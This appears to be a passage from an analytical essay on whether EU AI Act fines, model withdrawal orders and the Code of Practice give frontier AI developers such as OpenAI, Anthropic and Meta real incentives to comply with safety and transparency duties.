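Delay usually weakens a penalty, but for a company growing as fast as OpenAI, it can raise the ceiling enough to outweigh the discount. The ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If the Commission fined OpenAI in December 2026, the ceiling would be based on turnover in 2025. A month later, it would be based on the much higher turnover in 2026. But the Commission doesn't have to impose a larger fine just because the ceiling is higher.

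OpenAI may also dispute whose turnover counts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most advanced models in the EU. If only the Irish company's turnover counts, and it accounts for a fifth of OpenAI's $50 billion, the maximum fine falls from $1.5 billion to $300 million. The Commission has a good argument that the Act's definition of a provider also covers the American company that develops the model. If that argument failed, the Commission would have to hold the whole group responsible, and whether it could is as uncertain here as it is for Alibaba.

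The fine is also only part of *F*. A company under investigation has to pay lawyers and take engineers away from other work. Anthropic filed in October to sell its shares to the public, and it already discloses an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission in its prospectus. It would probably have to disclose a case in Brussels too. If the news took 1% off the value of a $500 billion company, shareholders would lose $5 billion, several times the maximum fine on Anthropic. It is unclear whether investors would react like that to a dispute about safety testing.

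The value of *p* differs from one breach to another. A missing training summary is easy to prove, so a company that omits one should expect to be caught. But the gain from omitting it may be larger than it looks, because a detailed summary can help authors and publishers sue. (Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books.) An inadequate test for biological risks is much harder to detect, and skipping a proper one may save weeks before a release. Fines deter least when a breach is both hard to detect and profitable, and many of the duties under Article 55 can be breached in this way.

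### Taking a model off the market

An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than a fine. If a fifth of OpenAI's sales, or $10 billion a year, came from the EU, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion would equal 55 days of those sales. An order that kept all of OpenAI's models off the EU market for six months would cost it $5 billion in sales, plus any later sales to customers who didn't come back.

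Anthropic would be especially exposed if its model became unavailable. Franzen reports that 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for what they use, much of it without a long-term commitment. That income would stop immediately, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing capacity, including one equipment lease that costs about $125 billion over five years.

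Even an unlikely withdrawal can therefore matter more than a likely fine. A 2% chance of losing $5 billion in sales has an expected cost of $100 million. A 50% chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum has an expected cost of $75 million. (Lost sales overstate the loss a little, since the company would save some running costs.)

A fine on Alphabet would be enormous, but losing Gemini in Europe for six months would leave most of its business unaffected.

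Developers may see almost no chance that the Commission would withdraw their models. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI writes that millions of people in Europe use its tools every day. Since May it has also worked with European cybersecurity agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced cyber models. If the Commission withdrew one of those models because its safeguards were weak, the agencies would lose a tool for defending hospitals and power grids, while a criminal gang outside the EU could keep using it.

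The Commission could more credibly threaten to keep a model off the market if it hasn't been released yet. A three-month delay would cause few complaints, because no European hospital would depend on the new model yet and the previous version would remain available. But if OpenAI lost a tenth of its European sales to rivals during those months, it would lose $250 million. That is more than a fine at a tenth of the maximum, and the loss would be immediate. The legal basis for such an interim measure is uncertain, but a developer that is about to release a model may not want to delay the release to find out whether the measure is legal.

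### Who signed the Code of Practice

Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code of Practice may indicate whether they expect sanctions, because signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

Euronews reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 but only 21 in September, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The eight names that disappeared, among them Lawise and Humane Technology, don't include any well-known model developer, and one new name joined. The position of the large American companies and Mistral didn't change:

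| Company | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Did not sign |

The post *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Although Meta rejected that code, the European Commission lists Meta among the companies that signed the 2026 code on marking AI-generated content.

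Meta's refusal suggests that it wasn't very worried about more questions from the AI Office. It could also hope for support at home, since the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. xAI made the odder choice of accepting only the safety chapter, which looks like the most demanding of the three, and leaving out transparency and copyright. Perhaps it thought that it could meet the safety commitments with little effort, or that it had more to lose from lawsuits over its training data than from the AI Office.

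The signatures are weak evidence that the companies fear the penalties. They signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, and some were mostly promising to continue what they already did. OpenAI, which says it was the first American company to sign, explained that clear and workable rules give companies "the certainty to keep building". A company would say this in public whatever its reasons for signing, but the explanation is also plausible for one that plans to comply anyway.

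### Products that came late to Europe

A company can also avoid a penalty by keeping a product out of the EU. Meta did this with its assistant, Meta AI, after Ireland's data protection authority objected to its plans. The assistant arrived in 41 European countries about a year late, and only as a text chatbot, according to *Meta AI expands to Europe after regulatory delays*. In 2024 Meta also withheld Llama models that could process images, and blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. OpenAI brought its video generator Sora to the EU almost three months after its American launch.

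All of this happened before the AI Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025. Data protection law delayed Meta AI, and a July 2026 study found that it slows the rollout of language models in Europe more generally (Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026)).

There is no well-known case of an American developer keeping a frontier model out of the EU because of the AI Act's rules on models. Tencent's Hunyuan licences exclude the EU, but they also exclude the United Kingdom, which has no comparable law, so the AI Act can't fully explain these exclusions.

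This could mean that developers don't take the Act seriously, but it could equally mean they have found that complying costs less than staying away.

### Did the Act change any safety practice?

The clearest example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, about ten weeks before the Commission's powers began. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first public document to match its safety practices to California's law and the EU Code.

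In April 2025, OpenAI dropped manipulation from the risk categories in its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The new document includes it again. The EU very probably caused this change. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, signatories to the Code have to manage four risks by default, including harmful manipulation. California's law can't easily explain the change, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI and loss of control, but not the manipulation of voters.

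The change isn't large so far. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of harm and sorts models into three tiers for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand, which may be right, but monitoring is also cheaper.

Other changes are procedural. OpenAI says it will decide at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. If it finds that it isn't keeping to the Code, it will draw up a plan to fix the problem. The board of the Irish company oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. An official could later hold OpenAI to these commitments, but they don't show that it has tested any model more thoroughly or delayed a release.

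OpenAI's own account is mixed evidence on whether the EU rules changed its practices. Two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". But most of the practices it described were older, such as testing by outside experts, the reports it publishes with major models, and the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023.

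### Other reasons to comply

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments had asked developers for voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks. Fear of a fine explains little of why a company with such a framework now sends one to the AI Office, because the company began this work before it faced any fine.

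California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. OpenAI earns $1 million in revenue in about ten minutes. If developers only weighed the penalty against the gain from not complying, they would ignore one that small, yet OpenAI wrote its new framework for California as well as for the EU. Either large companies generally obey clear laws, or they care more about the embarrassment than the money. Both explanations favor the AI Office, at least for duties that are clear and public.

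Following one set of practices in every market is also cheaper than following several. Uuk told Transformer in 2025 that frontier developers had shown interest in using the Code as a baseline worldwide. This saving is the mechanism behind the Brussels effect, but California and New York now push developers in the same direction, so the EU isn't solely responsible. A more recent American arrangement pushes them the other way. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with the European rules.

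Customers have influence too. More than 1,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. A bank that spends this much can demand documentation and security checks before it signs, and can move to a rival within weeks if it isn't satisfied. The AI Office can also demand documents and test models, but it can't threaten to move its business to a rival. However, customers mostly ask about risks to themselves, so a bank wants to know whether its data are safe but has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a virus.

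Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a severe enough AI incident could cause more damage than even the insurance industry could cover. A developer that believes this has a much stronger reason to test its models than a fine of a few hundred million dollars would give it. Competition weakens that reason, because each company bears the full burden of its own caution while its rivals may release first. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for permission to coordinate on safety with competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Amodei didn't mention that much of this was already law in Europe. Amodei evidently wants common rules, but he doesn't seem to have been thinking of the AI Office as their enforcer.

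Without enforcement, companies have kept some promises much better than others. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content (for example with watermarks), which the public can see, and worst on protecting their models' weights.
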